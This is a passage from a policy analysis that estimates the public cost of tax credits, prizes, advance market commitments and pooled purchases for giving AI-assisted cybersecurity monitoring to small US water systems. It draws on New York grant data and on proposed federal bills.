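The foundation set up by Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute has an average of $20,000 for each utility, which covers software, hardware, installation, continuing support and training. The money has to last as long as the utility stays in the programme, so it is not a yearly price. The average includes utilities far larger than a village's, which probably cost more to protect.

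New York's grants look more expensive, at about $36,000 or $59,000 a project, depending on which of two reported totals is right. Fisher and Needelman give a total of about $5.4 million, while PoliticsNY's *Long Island water districts get $4M in state grants to bolster cybersecurity* (2026) gives $9 million. Both report about $3 million for Nassau County and $1 million for Suffolk County, so the $3.6 million difference must have gone to the rest of the state. Fisher and Needelman published in the early hours of the day the governor announced the awards, so they may have had an incomplete list. The $9 million total is the better figure, and it lowers Long Island's share from about three-quarters to less than half.

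Protecting a system can still cost much more than $59,000. Under the original terms in the New York State Environmental Facilities Corporation's *Strengthening Essential Cybersecurity for Utilities and Resiliency Enhancement (SECURE) Program* (2026), the state pays the whole cost of an assessment, up to $50,000, but only 20% of an upgrade, up to $100,000. To receive the maximum for an upgrade, a town needs a project that costs at least $500,000, and it must find at least $400,000 of that itself. The grants cannot pay for subscription software, which rules out most monitoring services.

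The recipients also vary in size. MeriTalk SLG's *New York Awards $9M to Strengthen Cybersecurity at 153 Water Systems* lists one project for a town of 300 people and others that cover more than a million. One water district received $308,500, three times the published limit, so the state may have relaxed its terms when it raised the budget from $2.5 million.

A market price for monitoring a small water plant is harder to find, and the nearest public figures come from other kinds of buyer. At Tennessee's cost per computer, a plant with five computers would pay less than $1,200, but that would protect only its office machines. The Federal Communications Commission allows the smallest schools $15,000 a year. That figure is a regulator's view of a workable budget, not a price, but it is a reasonable upper figure for one small site.

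Labour is easier to price, since a visit from the circuit rider in the earlier example costs about $3,000. An assessment under New York's scheme can cost far more, but it can include a test attack and a written report comparing the system with federal guidelines. A town of 300 people probably needs the circuit rider's visit more than the report.

### The shared assumptions

The calculations below use the intrusion detector from the earlier examples. Figures marked "assumed" are illustrative and do not come from any source.

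| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Small systems | 40,000 | EPA data |
| Companies that try to build the tool | Two, each with an even chance of success | Assumed |
| Development cost | $3.3 million each, of which $3 million is testing | Assumed |
| Systems that would buy the tool without help | 2,000 | Assumed |
| Installation | $5,000 a system ($3,000 for a technician's visit, $2,000 for equipment) | Assumed, using the cost of a circuit rider |
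| Yearly service | $3,000 a system ($300 for AI computing, $1,900 for staff, $800 towards development and profit) | Assumed |
| Length of the programme | Five years, with every system joining at the start | Assumed |

The staff include those at a shared monitoring centre. Five years of protection cost $5,000 + 5 × $3,000 = $20,000 per system, the same as the foundation's budget per utility. The totals exclude administrative costs and are not adjusted for interest or inflation.

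### The four calculations

**A tax credit.** If the government refunds half of each company's testing costs in cash, it pays $1.5 million per company, or $3 million for two. The refund lowers each company's own cost to $1.8 million. Sales to the 2,000 willing buyers are worth $6 million if one company succeeds, or $3 million each if both do. Allowing for the chance of failure, each company expects about $2.25 million, which is more than its cost, so it goes ahead.

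The government spends the $3 million whether or not either tool works, and pays nothing afterwards. This spending does not directly protect any water system. A system that buys the tool pays the full $5,000 for installation and $3,000 a year, so its first-year cost is nearly 6% of the average small system's revenue.

Under a **staged prize**, each of the two companies receives $500,000 for a working prototype, and the first tool to pass an independent test wins $3 million. The funder then pays $4,000 for each of the first 1,000 plants still using the tool after a year, which covers most of the installation cost. The total is $1 million + $3 million + $4 million = $8 million. If neither tool passes, the funder spends $1 million.

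Each company has a 37.5% chance of winning the $3 million. Adding the prototype payment and expected sales gives about $3.9 million, which is more than the development cost. After the last payment, the funder owes nothing and the towns pay for the service.

Under an **advance market commitment**, each town pays $500 a year and the fund pays the remaining $17,500 of the $20,000 five-year cost. To protect half of all small systems, the fund needs 20,000 × $17,500 = $350 million. Two suppliers that each promise to serve 10,000 systems can draw up to $175 million each. A supplier that signs up only 2,500 systems collects about $44 million.

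If no tool passes the test, the funder spends nothing, although it cannot use the $350 million for anything else in the meantime. If one does, the funder pays $150 million in the first year and $50 million in each of the next four. After those five years, somebody must find $50 million a year to keep the service going.

**A pooled purchase.** The government buys the tool for every small system and charges the towns nothing. Installation in 40,000 systems at $5,000 each costs $200 million, and service at $3,000 per system costs $120 million a year, so the five-year total is $800 million. If the contract pays on delivery and no tool appears, the government pays nothing under it. The government could still spend $120 million to send the technicians to find exposed modems and change factory passwords.

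| Instrument | Public cost if no tool works | Public cost over five years if one does | Public cost each year after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | $3m | $3m | None |
| Staged prize | $1m | $8m | None |
| Advance market commitment for 20,000 systems | None | $350m | $50m |
| Pooled purchase for 40,000 systems | None, or $120m if the visits go ahead | $800m | $120m |

Orphan-drug incentives and the prize cost less only because they pay for a tool to be developed, while the advance market commitment and public procurement pay for towns to have it. Adding the $8 million prize to the advance market commitment would raise its cost by about 2%.

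The assumed price is also higher than a supplier would need at this scale. With 10,000 systems, it could recover its development cost, including the risk of failure, by charging each system about $200 a year above the cost of service, instead of $800. Competitive bidding that removed the other $600 would save about $60 million of the $350 million. Donors to the pneumococcal vaccine also had to consider whether they were overpaying, but a funder here would risk less by offering too little, because a second supplier could probably develop a monitoring tool faster than a vaccine.

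### If 10%, 50% or 90% of systems take part

The next table shows costs at different levels of uptake among the 40,000 systems. Under the pooled purchase, the government installs the tool at every system and pays for five years of service, whether or not the town uses it.

| Instrument | 10% (4,000 systems) | 50% (20,000 systems) | 90% (36,000 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax credit | $3m public, $80m from towns | $3m public, $400m from towns | $3m public, $720m from towns |
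| Staged prize | $8m public, $76m from towns | $8m public, $396m from towns | $8m public, $716m from towns |
| Advance market commitment | $70m public, $10m from towns | $350m public, $50m from towns | $630m public, $90m from towns |
| Pooled purchase | $800m public | $800m public | $800m public |

The 50% and 90% columns are unrealistic for the credit and the prize, because only 2,000 systems, or 5%, would buy the tool at full price, and neither instrument gives the rest a reason to buy it.

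The pooled purchase has the opposite weakness. The government pays $200,000 for each plant that uses the tool at 10% uptake, and about $22,000 at 90%. A contract that stopped the yearly payments wherever the tool was switched off would cut the total cost at 10% uptake from $800 million to $260 million, or $65,000 for each plant that uses the tool.

The advance market commitment pays $17,500 per plant at any level of uptake, but some of the money goes to the 2,000 towns that would have bought the tool anyway. At 10% uptake, these towns are half of the buyers, so each plant that would not otherwise have bought the tool costs $35,000. At 50% uptake, each of these extra plants costs about $19,400. A $350 million fund would run out if more than half of the systems joined.

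Existing programmes suggest that 10% of small systems would be easier to reach than 90%. New York's 153 projects equal less than 7% of the state's 2,299 community water systems, and some are for wastewater, but the budget limited their number. In 2021, 31% of all community systems had an open violation for failing to test, report or notify the public as the law requires, so 90% of small ones are unlikely to keep up a voluntary security service by themselves. The Alabama Rural Water Association has signed up 93% of its systems, but it sends people to visit them.

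Even 4,000 plants would be a large increase over what the federal government does now. The EPA (2026) reported finding security weaknesses at 277 water systems in 2025.

### If computing gets cheaper and labour does not

AI computing accounts for $300 of the $3,000 yearly service cost. If the price of computing fell by 90% and suppliers passed on the whole saving, each system would cost $270 less a year. The five-year cost per system would fall from $20,000 to $18,650, and the pooled purchase from $800 million to $746 million. Suppliers might instead spend the saving on running larger models over more data, which would give the towns a better service at the same price.

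Labour costs much more. The technician's visit and five years of staff time come to $3,000 + 5 × $1,900 = $12,500 a system. If AI tools halved that by drafting reports and sorting alerts, the pooled purchase would cost $250 million less. So a funder who wants to cut the total with AI should care more about how many hours a tool saves than about what its model costs.

A bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer would create a $100 million pilot at CISA to give infrastructure operators free access to frontier models (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). At $300 a system, AI computing for all 40,000 small systems would cost $12 million a year, so the pilot's budget would cover more than eight years of computing, but it would not cover the technicians.

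### Which assumption matters most

The cost estimates depend most on uptake, the share of plants that use the tool. As uptake rises from 10% to 90%, the cost of the advance market commitment rises ninefold, while the pooled purchase's cost per plant using the tool falls to one ninth.

The yearly price of the service comes second. If it were $15,000, like the schools' minimum budget, instead of $3,000, each system would cost $80,000 over five years, four times as much. The pooled purchase would then cost $3.2 billion, including $600 million a year for service. The $3,000 price depends on one shared centre being able to watch thousands of plants cheaply, and a funder should test that at a few hundred plants before committing to 40,000.

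The number of systems that need protection matters less to the cost. The sponsors of a bill to fund more circuit riders say 20% of American water systems have protection, according to SecurityWeek. If the same share of small systems had it, 8,000 would need nothing and the pooled purchase would cost $640 million. The share is probably lower among the smallest plants.

If development cost ten times as much, the two companies together would spend about $60 million more, less than a tenth of the cost of the pooled purchase. Any of the instruments that pay for service could cover the increase, but the credit and the prize would have to be much larger to attract the same companies.

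### Compared with $300 million a year

By comparison, the Water Cyber Shield Act would provide $300 million a year for drinking water, or $1.5 billion over five years. That is nearly twice the cost of the pooled purchase and more than four times the cost of the advance market commitment. The Record's *Senate Democrats introduce bill to distribute $300 million annually* describes the $300 million as covering wastewater too, but the bill text from the U.S. Senate has a separate sum for wastewater.

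The first year is tighter, because installing the tool everywhere at once would cost $320 million ($200 million for installation and $120 million for service), which is more than the whole authorisation. It would also need 800 technicians who each visit 50 plants a year, and rural areas already struggle to fill security jobs. If 160 technicians did the work over five years, the annual cost would start at $64 million and peak at $160 million in the fifth year. The last plants would wait years for protection, so the government should start with plants that have exposed controllers.

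The $300 million is for public water systems of every size, including those at schools and campsites, so small systems would get only part of it. If states divided it by population instead of by need, systems serving 3,300 people or fewer would receive about 7%, or $21 million a year. Over five years, that would pay the advance market commitment's subsidy for 6,000 of these systems, or 15%. How states judge need could therefore matter more to small towns than the total amount.

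Congress may also appropriate much less, although the bill would carry any unfunded part of the authorisation over to a later year. The $25 million a year in the wider water bill would run from 2027 to 2030 and would have to cover natural hazards as well as cyberattacks, according to WaterISAC. Even if all $100 million went to cybersecurity at small systems, it would pay for four years of subsidised service at about 6,700 of them, or one in six.
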